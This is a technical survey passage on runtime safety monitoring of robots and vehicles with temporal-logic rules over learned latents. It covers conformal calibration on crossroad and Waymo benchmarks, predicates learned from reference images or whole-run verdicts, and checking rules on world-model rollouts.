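Hoxha and colleagues describe the semantic basis as temporal-logic monitoring's counterpart to a predictive state representation. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced predictive state representations in 2001 as an alternative to models with hidden states. Such a representation describes a system's state by the probabilities that "tests" succeed, meaning that certain observations would follow if an agent took certain actions.

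*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives these representations from an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. If the table has rank k, there are k core tests whose probabilities give the probability of any other test as a fixed weighted sum. No smaller set works with weighted sums, although a smaller set may be enough with nonlinear functions. The semantic basis plays a similar role, with minima and maxima in place of weighted sums.

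But a predictive state representation can also be updated from its own values. After history h, action a and observation o, the new probability of core test q is

$$p(q \mid h\,a\,o) = \frac{p(a\,o\,q \mid h)}{p(a\,o \mid h)}$$

and both terms on the right are weighted sums of the old core probabilities. The semantic basis has no such rule. Suppose the clearance in front of a robot has a robustness of 1 at every step except one, where it was −0.5. If that step was three steps ago or four steps ago, all 70 entries are the same, because no window ends between the two. One step later, with another reading of 1, the minimum over the five-step window is −0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The semantic basis is therefore not a monitor state, and the network has to predict it from images again at every step.

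The two representations also differ in what information they can discard. In the corridor example, a lamp flashes red or green and nothing later depends on the colour. A predictive state representation therefore drops the colour, but a semantic basis with the building block "red at some time in the last three steps" must keep it. Training a predictive state representation requires only actions and observations, whereas training a semantic basis requires the true values of the predicates.

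### Calibrating before or after combining over time

The rolling monitor uses per-step decoding. Its network predicts the seven current predicate values, and a buffer stores them until it contains the full predicate history. The semantic-basis monitor predicts all 70 building blocks at once. Both networks have the same type of encoder.

Each monitor predicts the robustness and subtracts a margin, called the radius, to get a lower bound. If the bound is at least zero, the monitor certifies the step as safe. Otherwise it reports "uncertain", so it never reports a violation. Conformal prediction sets the radius from errors in held-out runs, with a target coverage of 90%. Only overestimates count as errors, because an underestimate can't make an unsafe step look safe.

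To cover the whole family at once, the score of a calibration example is the largest scaled overestimate among all entries,

$$s = \max_\ell \frac{\max(0,\ \hat B_\ell - B_\ell)}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\hat B_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are the predicted and true values of entry ℓ and $\sigma_\ell$ is a fixed scale. If C is the calibrated bound on this score, then $\hat B_\ell - C\sigma_\ell$ is a lower bound for every entry at the same time. Because raising an entry never lowers a decoder's result, putting these lower bounds into any decoder gives a lower bound for its formula. There is no need to divide the 10% failure rate among the entries or the formulas.

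The important difference between the monitors is when the calibration happens. Take "the pedestrian has been far for the last three steps", and suppose a calibration run contains these margins (distance minus 2 m):

| Step | True margin | Predicted margin | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ago | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| One step ago | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Now | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the three | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

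The rolling monitor calibrates before combining, so its score is the worst overestimate among the three readings, which is 1.0. That error doesn't affect the minimum, because the pedestrian was far away at that step. A monitor that calibrates after combining compares only the two minima, and its score is 0.1. With a longer window, the rolling monitor has to cover the worst error among more readings, so its radius grows. The semantic-basis monitor avoids this increase, but its network must predict minima and maxima over time, which is harder.

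### Results on the crossroad and on Waymo data

In the simulated crossroad, a robot drives to a goal while three pedestrians converge on its path. Some of the overhead images contain fog, compression artefacts or noise. This benchmark uses 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The second benchmark uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recorded traffic scenes: 50,000 for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scene has 88 steps at ten per second.

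Hoxha and colleagues calibrated for two guarantees. Under the random-time guarantee, the bound holds with 90% probability at a randomly chosen step of a new run. Under the whole-episode guarantee, it holds at every step in 90% of new runs. The table gives the radius for "the clearance in front has been sufficient at every step in the window", followed by the share of steps that the monitor certified:

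| Benchmark and steps back | Semantic-basis, random time | Rolling, random time | Semantic-basis, whole episode | Rolling, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 | 0.33 (98.9%) | 0.21 (98.6%) | 5.78 (54.2%) | 6.67 (53.0%) |
| Crossroad, 4 | 0.39 (96.7%) | 0.38 (95.8%) | 5.82 (49.8%) | 6.67 (49.1%) |
| Crossroad, 16 | 0.56 (87.4%) | 2.25 (60.0%) | 5.61 (36.5%) | 6.67 (36.2%) |
| Waymo, 1 | 0.81 (98.1%) | 0.91 (98.1%) | 5.96 (70.7%) | 4.27 (78.8%) |
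| Waymo, 4 | 0.82 (96.9%) | 1.64 (91.0%) | 6.36 (64.1%) | 4.27 (75.4%) |
| Waymo, 16 | 1.91 (85.5%) | 2.94 (74.4%) | 8.78 (40.7%) | 4.27 (65.5%) |

Under the random-time guarantee on the crossroad, the rolling monitor has the smaller radius for short windows, but at 16 steps the semantic-basis monitor's radius is a quarter of the rolling monitor's. Hoxha and colleagues place the crossover near a horizon of 3, although the two radii are still practically equal at 4. On Waymo, the semantic-basis monitor has the smaller radius at every horizon. Coverage stayed above 90% for both monitors on every formula.

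Both also did much better than a baseline that calibrates each reading separately and divides the allowed failure rate among the readings. The baseline's radius was 6.68 on the crossroad at 16 steps. It is weak for long windows because the rate is divided among more readings. At 16 steps there are 17, and each may fail in only 0.6% of cases.

Under the whole-episode guarantee, the rolling monitor's radius doesn't depend on the window length, because the calibration already has to cover the worst reading anywhere in the run. This gives the rolling monitor a clear advantage on Waymo, where with a 16-step window it certifies 65.5% of steps, against 40.7% for the semantic-basis monitor. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage on both benchmarks, but their crossroad results still slightly favour the semantic-basis monitor.

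The choice of guarantee depends on the use. The random-time guarantee allows the bound to fail at 10% of steps, or once a second on average at ten frames per second. This may be acceptable for estimating how often a fleet obeys a rule. For a monitor that decides whether a car may speed up, the whole-episode guarantee is closer to what an engineer would want, but the episodes here last under nine seconds. The worst error in an hour of driving is likely to be larger than in one of these episodes, and calibrating for it would require many hour-long runs.

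Each radius in the table also covers only one formula. Hoxha and colleagues stored the calibration errors and computed each radius from only the entries its formula needs. Changing the formula therefore requires no new data, but the 90% guarantee then holds for each formula separately. They do not report a radius for the whole family at once, which is the guarantee the theory was built to provide. Such a radius can't be smaller than the largest radius for any single formula. On Waymo, one rule has a semantic-basis radius of 4.48 under the random-time guarantee, so covering the whole family would raise the radius for front clearance from 0.82 to at least 4.48. An engineer who needs only ten rules could calibrate on the entries those ten use, which would probably increase the radii less.

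### A combination that the experiment leaves out

The two monitors differ both in what the network predicts and in when calibration happens, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap at 16 steps comes from each difference. A third monitor could store its predictions of the current predicates, compute the formula from them, and calibrate only the result. The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues does this for predicted future states.

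For a single predicate over a single window, this change can shrink the rolling monitor's radius but never increase it, because the predicted minimum or maximum never exceeds the true one by more than the worst overestimate among the readings. The change also would not require a new network for each formula. A program could compute all 70 building blocks from the stored readings in every calibration run and calibrate them together, which gives the same guarantee as the semantic-basis monitor.

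The radius of 2.25 is therefore evidence against calibrating before combining. It is not evidence that per-step decoding itself is worse over long windows.

### Rules that are almost never broken

Nine of the 16 formulas in the results, including every formula in the comparison of window lengths, were true at 100% of test steps after rounding. A monitor that always reports "safe" would get a nearly perfect score on these nine. A Waymo rule for lane changes, which requires clearance in front, on the left and on the right, had no false certificates, but that result means little for the same reason.

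The comparison of radii is still valid, because a radius measures how far predictions exceed the true values, whether or not those values are close to zero. The share of certified steps is also informative, because it shows how often the monitor would hold back a safe robot. But these formulas can't show how well the monitors handle violations.

The crossroad results suggest that the semantic-basis monitor certifies a large share of unsafe steps. For the 16-step window, it certified 87.4% of all steps, and about 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. If the share of safe steps rounds to 100%, fewer than 0.5% of steps were unsafe, so the monitor must have certified more than 40% of the unsafe steps. The rolling monitor, whose radius was four times larger, wrongly certified less than half as many steps.

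### Unsafe steps that received a certificate

Some of the Waymo predicates are false more often. The results label three of them s, τ and h. The table shows the random-time results for formulas that require a predicate to have held now and at each of the last four steps:

| Predicate | Steps truly safe | Certified: semantic-basis | Certified: rolling | Unsafe steps certified: semantic-basis | Unsafe steps certified: rolling |
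|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 96% | 85.0% | 71.9% | 31.9% | 10.4% |
| τ | 62% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| h | 40% | 21.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| All three | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For s, the semantic-basis monitor wrongly certifies almost a third of the unsafe steps. This is compatible with 90% coverage because only about 40 in 1,000 steps are unsafe. The semantic-basis monitor certifies 13 of these, and the rolling monitor certifies 4.

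With its smaller radius, the semantic-basis monitor correctly certifies about 122 more steps in 1,000 than the rolling monitor, but it also wrongly certifies about 9 more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong certificate. A fairer comparison would adjust the radii until both monitors wrongly certify the same share of unsafe steps, and then count the correct certificates. Under the whole-episode guarantee, neither monitor wrongly certified any unsafe step in the test data. For s, the semantic-basis monitor certified 52.0% of steps under this guarantee, and the rolling monitor certified 46.1%.

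Another remedy is to calibrate on unsafe cases alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) do this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to limit the share of dangerous situations that a warning system misses. They applied the method to driver warnings and robotic grasping, and in many setups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) similarly sets a pilot's alert threshold from trajectories that became unsafe.

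The Waymo data would allow this for s. One random step from each of the 1,066 calibration scenes gives about 43 unsafe examples, enough for a 5% limit on misses but not for a 1% limit, which needs 99. But each formula has its own unsafe cases and needs its own threshold. If a formula is never violated in the calibration data, the method can't provide a useful threshold for it.

In the last row of the table, the combined rule is true at 34% of steps, but the semantic-basis monitor certifies only 2.6% and the rolling monitor 0.2%. Under the whole-episode guarantee, both figures round to zero. This doesn't affect the validity of the certificates, but a car that slowed down whenever its monitor reported "uncertain" would hardly ever drive at normal speed. A combined rule is harder to certify because its value is the lowest of its three parts' values and its radius has to cover errors in all three.

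### Four frames and a window of 16 steps

The semantic-basis monitor has no recurrent memory or buffer. Its longest building blocks cover 17 steps, but its encoder takes only four frames, so it has to infer from those frames what probably happened more than three steps ago. This often works in smooth traffic. For example, if the nearest car is 20 metres away and moving slowly, it was almost certainly not within 2 metres a second earlier.

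The small radius at 16 steps is therefore not evidence that a latent contains the past. Unlike the rolling monitor, which has a buffer, the semantic-basis monitor can't detect an earlier close encounter that left no trace in the last four frames. This may be one reason it certifies more unsafe steps, though its smaller radius would also have that effect.

The coverage guarantee still holds despite this objection, but the errors may be concentrated in runs where something unusual happened and left no visible sign. Giving the semantic-basis monitor a recurrent encoder would test whether it can use actual memory. Even then, the longest window on Waymo covers only the previous 1.6 seconds.

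### Where the true values come from

Calibration requires the true value of every predicate in the held-out runs. The simulator provides these values for the crossroad, and for Waymo they come from recorded tracks of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that an automatic system produced these tracks from laser scans after the drive, using frames from before and after each moment. The tracks are more accurate than those a car can compute while driving, but they are still estimates. If the system missed a pedestrian, the guarantee applies only to the recorded tracks, which leave that pedestrian out.

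Hoxha and colleagues drew the monitor's images as 64-by-64-pixel overhead views of the recorded scenes, so these aren't camera frames either. The traffic is real, but the images have no glare or rain, and the monitor doesn't have to recognise pedestrians in photographs. The result supports the calibration method on realistic motion but doesn't show how large the radii would be with real cameras.

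The calibration and test scenes are also random samples from the same part of the dataset, which Waymo selected for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns. A car on the road will encounter a different mixture of situations. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with their own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2023. Short gaps between cars and abrupt braking were rarer in the dataset than in the footage, and smoothing the tracks may hide sudden movements. Part of the difference may come from newer driving software and the choice of city. Still, a safety monitor matters most when gaps are short or cars brake hard, so a radius calibrated on the Waymo scenes could be too small in practice.

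Hoxha and colleagues suggest the robust form of conformal prediction for such shifts. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) includes the fact that no quantity computed from a run can shift more than the runs themselves. A single limit on how much the runs have shifted therefore covers the errors of every formula, though someone still has to choose that limit.

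### Replies and related comparisons

No reply, replication or follow-up to this comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest related evidence is about predicting whether a camera-controlled vehicle will be safe a given number of steps ahead. One design predicts safety directly from images, much as the semantic-basis monitor predicts a combined value. The other forecasts future observations and then judges them, which is closer to per-step decoding.

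Which design did better changed with the networks. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) found that direct prediction was better and that forecasting got worse faster as the horizon grew. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer world models, including transformers, and found that forecasting was better over long horizons. Both studies only consider whether a single state is safe, so they don't settle which design is better for temporal formulas. They do suggest that a ranking obtained with one small encoder, such as the one used in the crossroad and Waymo experiments, may not hold for a better encoder.

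## Where the atomic predicates come from

Nearly all the decoders described so far learned from the true value of each predicate at each step. Outside a simulator, people have to supply these values and label the data again for each new predicate. To reduce this work, an engineer can supply a few images in which the predicate is true, or people can judge whole runs and a training procedure can find predicates that would explain their verdicts.

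### Distance to a reference image

An encoder trained on many images tends to give similar scenes similar latents. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use this similarity to define predicates. For "the gripper is not holding the block", an engineer picks a few images of an empty gripper, and the encoder turns them into a set G of target latents. The predicate holds at step t if

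$$\min_{g \in G} d(z_t, g) \le \varepsilon$$

where $z_t$ is the current latent, d a distance such as the ordinary straight-line one, and ε a threshold. Embedding Temporal Logic combines such predicates with the usual temporal operators. The robustness of a predicate is ε minus the smallest distance.

In the paper's worked example, the formula is "the gripper never holds the object" and ε is 0.409. Over four steps, the distances to the nearest target are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate's robustness is ε minus the distance, which gives 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02, and the formula's robustness is the minimum of these values. The monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, where the gripper has in fact grasped the object. These margins are distances between latents, so the 0.006 at the third step doesn't measure how many millimetres the gripper had left.

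### Choosing the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues still need some labelling, because they set the threshold using runs with a true label at every step. One of their two methods tries every distance that occurs in the labelled runs and keeps the threshold with the highest F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the predicate detects).

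The other method uses conformal prediction to protect recall. For each calibration run, it takes the largest distance among the steps where the predicate is really true, since any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those steps. It then picks one of these values as the threshold, using the same rank rule as split conformal prediction. With a target of 90%, the predicate detects every true step in at least 90% of new runs, provided that these come from the same source as the calibration runs.

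They tested both on a simulated car seen from above, with 40 runs for calibration and 60 for testing:

| Predicate | Precision, F1 threshold | Recall, F1 threshold | Precision, conformal threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The F1 scores are 0.85 and 0.80. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal, as intended, but slightly lowered it for the obstacle, the predicate that matters for safety. In a simulated pick-and-place task, recall fell further, from nearly 1 to 0.88 for "grasped" and 0.92 for "placed". The guarantee allows these drops because it only sets a minimum, and the F1 threshold may already be more lenient. An engineer who wants high recall can use the larger of the two thresholds, and the guarantee will still hold because a larger threshold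 only adds detections.

High recall is also the wrong goal for some predicates. In the pedestrian rule, missing a "near" can hide a violation, but so can a false "slow". The threshold for speed should therefore protect the recall of "fast", not of "slow". (A reference photograph can't define either one for an encoder that sees single frames, because a still image doesn't show speed.)

The predicates agreed with the truth in over 96% of frames, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the precision and recall for the goal imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames. For the obstacle, about three in ten detections were false. One false detection is enough to make the rule "the car never comes near the obstacle" count as violated for the rest of a run, but the results for this rule are only frame by frame.

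### Manipulation, and an order that was always right

On three simulated manipulation tasks, Kapoor and colleagues compared their method with two detectors that measure how unusual a latent is compared with those from successful runs. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Stacking blocks | Sorting blocks | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images, F1 threshold | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
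| Reference images, conformal threshold | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |
| Density model of successful runs (logpZO) | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| Clusters of successful runs (PCA-kmeans) | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |

The average advantage is small, and it disappears with the conformal threshold. Reference images also give each condition its own predicate, an advantage that these scores don't measure. Separate predicates matter for formulas about the order of events, because a general detector of unusual scenes can't distinguish one event from another.

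The real footage came from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. On five tasks with two to four phases each, the monitor had a mean F1 of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, scored 0.390 and got two orders right. It is a two-billion-parameter model from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do. Accurate predicates and a correct order didn't always go together. The monitor got the order right on the task with its lowest F1 (0.531) and wrong on a task where its F1 was 0.839.

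A further DROID test shows how this can happen. The formula was "the gripper holds something, and later releases it", and the monitor was right in all 15 test episodes. But "released" had a precision of only 0.162, with a recall of 1 and an agreement of 0.163, so the monitor marked it true at practically every frame. The formula was therefore satisfied whenever the monitor detected "holds" anywhere before the end. The experimenters had selected episodes that contain a grasp followed by a release, so the right answer was always "yes".

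Kapoor and colleagues attribute the low precision to the fact that an open gripper looks the same before a grasp as after a release. Their true labels define "released" as "the gripper is open now and has held something before". This is a past-time formula, so no threshold on a single-frame latent could have recovered it. The remedy is to use reference images for "open" and "holding" and have the external monitor compute "open, and once holding".

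### When closeness has the wrong meaning

A reference image shows a whole scene, but the predicate concerns one aspect of it. Suppose a latent has only two coordinates, the distance to a pedestrian in metres and the brightness of the scene, on a scale where daylight and dusk are 4 apart. The reference image shows a pedestrian at 1 m in daylight:

| New frame | Distance from the reference latent | Correct value of "near" |
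|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m, dusk | 4.03 | true |
| Pedestrian at 4 m, daylight | 3.00 | false |

Every threshold that accepts the first frame also accepts the second, so calibrating the threshold can't solve this problem. Adding a reference image taken at dusk would solve it, because the predicate uses the nearest target. But if ten irrelevant features can each take two values, covering every combination requires 1,024 images.

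*AnySafe* is a safety filter that receives its constraint as an image at run time, for example a picture of objects in a part of the table that a robot arm must keep clear. It changes how distance between latents is measured by using a small network, the projector, to map them to a new space where similarity is meant to reflect only what matters for the constraint. For a simulated car, the projector's training target was a score that falls as the distance between the car's positions in two images grows. Conformal prediction then set the similarity threshold, using pairs of images in which the car's positions were less than half a metre apart as the positive examples.

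The filter judged 8.2% of unsafe states to be safe with the projector and 48.0% without it. The study lists these as false positives, and its precision and recall imply that "positive" means safe. On the real robot arm, similarities between raw image features also did not track the objects' positions. The projector needs labels, in this case object positions from 300 trajectories, plus 4,000 labelled images for calibration. A user can then specify a new forbidden region with one picture, and the filter recognised a region between the ones used for comparison.

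This seems to conflict with the F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 above, since Kapoor and colleagues used the encoder from *AnySafe*'s car simulation, apparently without a projector. But the tasks differ. Kapoor and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each of a few fixed places, while *AnySafe* needs one threshold that works for 50 different constraint images and a similarity that changes smoothly enough to train a controller. Raw latents may be good enough for a few predicates that someone has checked individually, but not for arbitrary images supplied by a user.

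A projector that works for one predicate can discard information that another depends on. The projector in *AnySafe* keeps the car's position but loses its heading. When the filter received only projected latents, the car stayed safe in 50.4% of test runs, compared with 92.4% when it received the original latents. It is therefore better to keep the original latents and use a separate projector for each kind of predicate.

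Memory can also distort distances between latents. If a recurrent latent still encodes a past encounter, two scenes that are identical now but have different histories will have different latents. The raw distance to a reference latent then reflects similarity in both the present scene and its history.

### Predicates from verdicts on whole runs

The other source needs only a known formula and a verdict for each run, such as "this driver broke the rule", without any reference images. Elena Umili, Roberto Capobianco and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced a version of this task in 2023. In their version, a network sees sequences of images and must learn what each image shows from a label on the whole sequence.

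*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses a probabilistic automaton to learn the predicates from a label on the whole run. A neural network outputs a probability for each predicate at each step, and independent belief updating turns these into probabilities for the states of the formula's automaton. At the end of the run, the method sums the probabilities of the accepting states and compares the total with the label. Every operation is differentiable, so the error can be backpropagated through the automaton to the network's predictions for each image. The same method could train a probe on latents, although these studies train image networks.

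Their running example is the rule "if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be fast at the next step". Suppose the network gives these probabilities for two images:

| Image | Tired | Blocked | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The automaton starts in "unrestricted". After the first image, it is still there with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and has moved to "must not be fast" with probability 0.86. The rule is broken only if the automaton is in "must not be fast" and the second image shows a fast car, so the probability of a violation is 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and the probability that the rule has held is 0.742.

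Now suppose the label is "violated". Training will raise the probability of a violation, which is

$$\big(1 - (1 - t_1)(1 - b_1)\big)\, f_2$$

where $t_1$ and $b_1$ are the probabilities of "tired" and "blocked" in the first image, and $f_2$ that of "fast" in the second. The derivative shows how strongly the label acts on each reading. It is 0.86 for $f_2$, 0.21 for $t_1$, 0.06 for $b_1$, and zero for the other three. If the driver was in fact awake and the road blocked, the label still pushes "tired" up 3.5 times as strongly as "blocked", because the network already leaned that way. Other runs have to correct this mistake.

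Manginas and colleagues tested the method on sequences of noisy emoji images, with three to five predicates and 200 labelled training sequences per rule. At lengths of 10, 20 and 30, it gave the right verdict for 94% to 100% of test sequences. FuzzyA, the earlier method by Umili and her colleagues, was right for 50% to 98%. Manginas and colleagues attribute the difference to FuzzyA's use of truth values between 0 and 1 in place of probabilities. They do not report accuracy for individual predicates. Their method also has the same weakness as independent belief updating when one misleading object stays in view.

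### How the training signal reaches each step

The automaton can become very large, so some newer methods evaluate the formula directly on truth values between 0 and 1. In *T-ILR*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2025) did this for sequences of handwritten digits. When each image showed one of two symbols, the network recognised at least 99.8% of images for sequences of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps. With four symbols, it recognised only 50% to 67%. They attribute the drop to the number of possible sequences growing so fast that a single yes-or-no label carries too little information.

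Much of the trouble turned out to come from the way the method computed "and" and "or". Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, compared three definitions. In the table, a and b are the truth values of the two parts, and the last column shows which readings get a training signal from "always" over n steps:

| Definition | a and b | a or b | Readings that get a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
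| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | only the lowest |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | nearly all |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | none, unless the average exceeds (n − 1)/n |

The Gödel rules use minima and maxima, as robustness does. They work well for evaluating a formula, because errors at single steps can't add up, but poorly for training, because each run corrects only one reading. With the Łukasiewicz rules, "always" over ten steps gives no training signal until the readings average more than 0.9, which is rare for an untrained network.

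The experiments used 1,000 sequences of 2 to 10 steps, with three images at each step and formulas that involve two to eight classes of image:

| Classes | Product: images right | Product: sequences right | Gödel: images right | Gödel: sequences right | Łukasiewicz: images right | Łukasiewicz: sequences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 90.0% | 64.0% | 90.6% |
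| 6 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 32.1% | 88.6% | 49.2% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 37.6% | 87.7% |

With the product rules, the method also worked on much longer sequences. With eight classes, it recognised about 96% of images and gave the right verdict for 93% to 95% of sequences at every length from 20 to 200 steps. At 200 steps, its logic took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 24 seconds for FuzzyA and 33 seconds for Manginas and colleagues' method.

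These tests also cast doubt on the claimed advantage of probabilities over fuzzy truth values. Andreoni and colleagues tested the original FuzzyA and a revised version that trains on cross-entropy. In one test with eight classes, the revised version recognised 91.5% of images, compared with 22.0% for the original and 88.4% for the probabilistic method. They found that the loss function explains most of the difference between the two versions, so it may also explain much of the original's poor performance against the probabilistic automaton.

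All these sequences consist of images drawn at random, so every class is common and every order occurs. In driving, near misses are rare and consecutive frames look alike, so 200 frames contain far less information about the predicates than 200 random digits. Accuracy would probably be lower on driving data than in these results.

### Right verdicts from wrong predicates

With eight classes and the Gödel rules, the network recognised 19.9% of images, not much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but gave the right verdict for 86.2% of sequences. Most of this gap probably comes from an uneven mix of labels. Ordinary recurrent networks that had learned next to nothing about the images scored about as well on the verdicts. In the experiments with longer sequences, where the labels were more balanced, the Gödel version recognised 15% to 18% of images and gave the right verdict for only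 50% to 57% of sequences.

In a test with two classes, a recurrent network replaced the formula. It gave the right verdict for 99.5% of sequences, while its image classifier labeled 65.8% of images correctly (guessing would get 50%). The network had learned to tell the sequences apart, but its training did not tie the classifier's first output to the first digit.

Keeping the formula in the model ties the outputs to the predicates, but only as far as the formula itself distinguishes them. Take "a at some time and b at some time", where a means that a robot is at its charger and b that it is at the sink. A classifier that always confuses the two gives these results:

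| What happened | What the classifier reads | Correct verdict | Verdict from the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| charger, then sink | sink, then charger | true | true |
| sink, then charger | charger, then sink | true | true |
| charger twice | sink twice | false | false |
| neither | neither | false | false |

The verdict is right in every possible run, although every reading of the charger or the sink is wrong. The training loss is the same as for a perfect classifier, so more runs can't help, and chance decides which of the two solutions training finds. Researchers call such a solution a shortcut. In general, if π changes the readings at each step, and

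$$\varphi(\pi(x_1), \dots, \pi(x_n)) = \varphi(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for every training run $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then verdicts on φ can't show whether the classifier has learned x or π(x).

Safety rules can have the same symmetry. "The oven is never on while kitchen paper is nearby" means the same thing if "oven on" and "paper nearby" swap places, so a monitor for this rule alone would still be correct with the predicates swapped. But if someone adds "the oven is off within ten minutes" and reuses the "oven on" predicate, the monitor would check whether the paper is gone within ten minutes. This undermines a main reason for decoding predicates at every step, which is to let new formulas reuse them.

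The pedestrian rule is safer in this respect because it depends on the order of steps. Each step has four readings (near or far, slow or fast). "Near, fast" is the only one that breaks the rule in a single step. Among the other three, the only pair that breaks it is "near, slow" followed by "far, fast". Any consistent misreading would therefore change the verdict on some run of one or two steps, so the verdicts on all such runs determine the predicates completely.

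But this requires runs that break the rule. If every driver in the training data obeys it, every verdict is "satisfied", and a classifier that always outputs "far" fits all of them.

Some shortcuts do not depend on symmetry. One detection per encounter is enough to evaluate "the pedestrian was near at some time" correctly, so a classifier may learn to recognise only the easiest frame of each encounter, such as the one where the pedestrian is largest in the image. The pedestrian rule, however, requires the vehicle to stay slow until two steps after the last close frame, so a monitor that missed that frame would let the vehicle speed up too early.

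### Removing shortcuts

If swapping two predicates doesn't change the verdicts on one formula, verdicts on a second formula can distinguish them. For the robot, "no visit to the sink before the charger" is enough, because a run that goes to the sink first violates it but would appear to satisfy it if the sink and charger predicates were swapped.

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) found that predicates can be learned from the rewards in reinforcement learning if the agent trains on many tasks. Earlier work had found such rewards too sparse for learning predicates from a single task. Their agent receives a different temporal formula in each episode and sees only images of its surroundings. Its reward is 1 once it has satisfied the formula, −1 once it has made this impossible, and 0 until then. A classifier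 learns the predicates from these rewards while the agent learns to act. The agents did almost as well as agents given the true predicates, including on new formulas.

One of their example tasks shows why a single formula is not enough. The agent must visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order and avoid lava. The grid also contains an apple, but the formula does not include it, so the classifier cannot learn from this task's rewards to tell the apple from an empty cell.

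Giving each formula its own verdict matters. In the digit experiments, larger formulas combined smaller ones under a single label, and the images became harder to learn as the formulas grew. A person who watches a drive and judges four rules separately provides up to four times as much information as one who gives a single overall verdict, with little extra work.

Labelling a few steps can remove a swap. If the classifier already separates the two places, one labelled image of the charger is enough to tell which predicate is which. With n interchangeable predicates, there are n! ways to name them, and labelled examples of n − 1 of them are enough to name them all. LTLZinc, a benchmark for these methods, goes further and pretrains its classifier on labelled images, because training may not converge otherwise.

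Labels for the monitor state are a compromise between labelling every predicate and labelling only whole runs. For the robot, the label "has visited only the charger so far" distinguishes the charger from the sink, which the final verdict can't do. Manginas and colleagues used such labels for surveillance videos of pairs of people, where the automaton's state was "meeting", "moving together" or neither. Their network was given the correct state at every frame and had to learn simpler predicates such as "walking" and "inactive". With eight training videos, it reached an F1 of 0.85 for the states on three test videos, against 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for a recurrent network. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the labels were unusually clean because the automaton had produced them from the true activities.

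Knowledge of how the world changes can help as well, if it treats the confused predicates differently. A robot's battery charges only at the charger, so a classifier that reads "charger" while the battery runs down must be wrong. A rule that the robot needs at least ten steps to get from one place to the other wouldn't help, because it remains true after a swap. (Developers can also build named concepts into a world model's latents during training, so that its predictions come with predicates.)

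A probe that reads recurrent latents instead of single-frame images can learn a further shortcut. Suppose the probe should detect "near now" from each latent, and the training verdicts are for "once near". If the latent retains information about a past encounter, the probe may learn "has been near" instead. Every verdict is still right, because applying "once" to "once near" gives "once near" again. But under the pedestrian rule, a monitor with this probe would keep the vehicle slow for the rest of the drive after a single encounter. A single-frame classifier can't make this mistake unless the encounter leaves a visible trace. For a probe on recurrent latents, the most useful steps to label are the ones just after an encounter ends, when "near now" is false and "has been near" is true.

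## Evaluating formulas on imagined futures

A monitor that follows a real run can report a violation only after it has happened. A world model allows an earlier check because it can predict the latents that would follow a proposed action. If the formula fails in too many of these predicted futures, the controller can choose a different action.

### From the real past into a rollout

A rollout is a sequence of latents that the model generates without new observations. Checking a proposed action takes five steps:

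1. Copy the current monitor state, which summarises the real past.
2. Starting from the current latent, apply the proposed action and then actions from a fixed policy, sampling each next latent from the model.
3. Decode the atomic predicates from each imagined latent.
4. Advance the copied monitor with these predicates.
5. Repeat with fresh copies, and count how many end in "violated".

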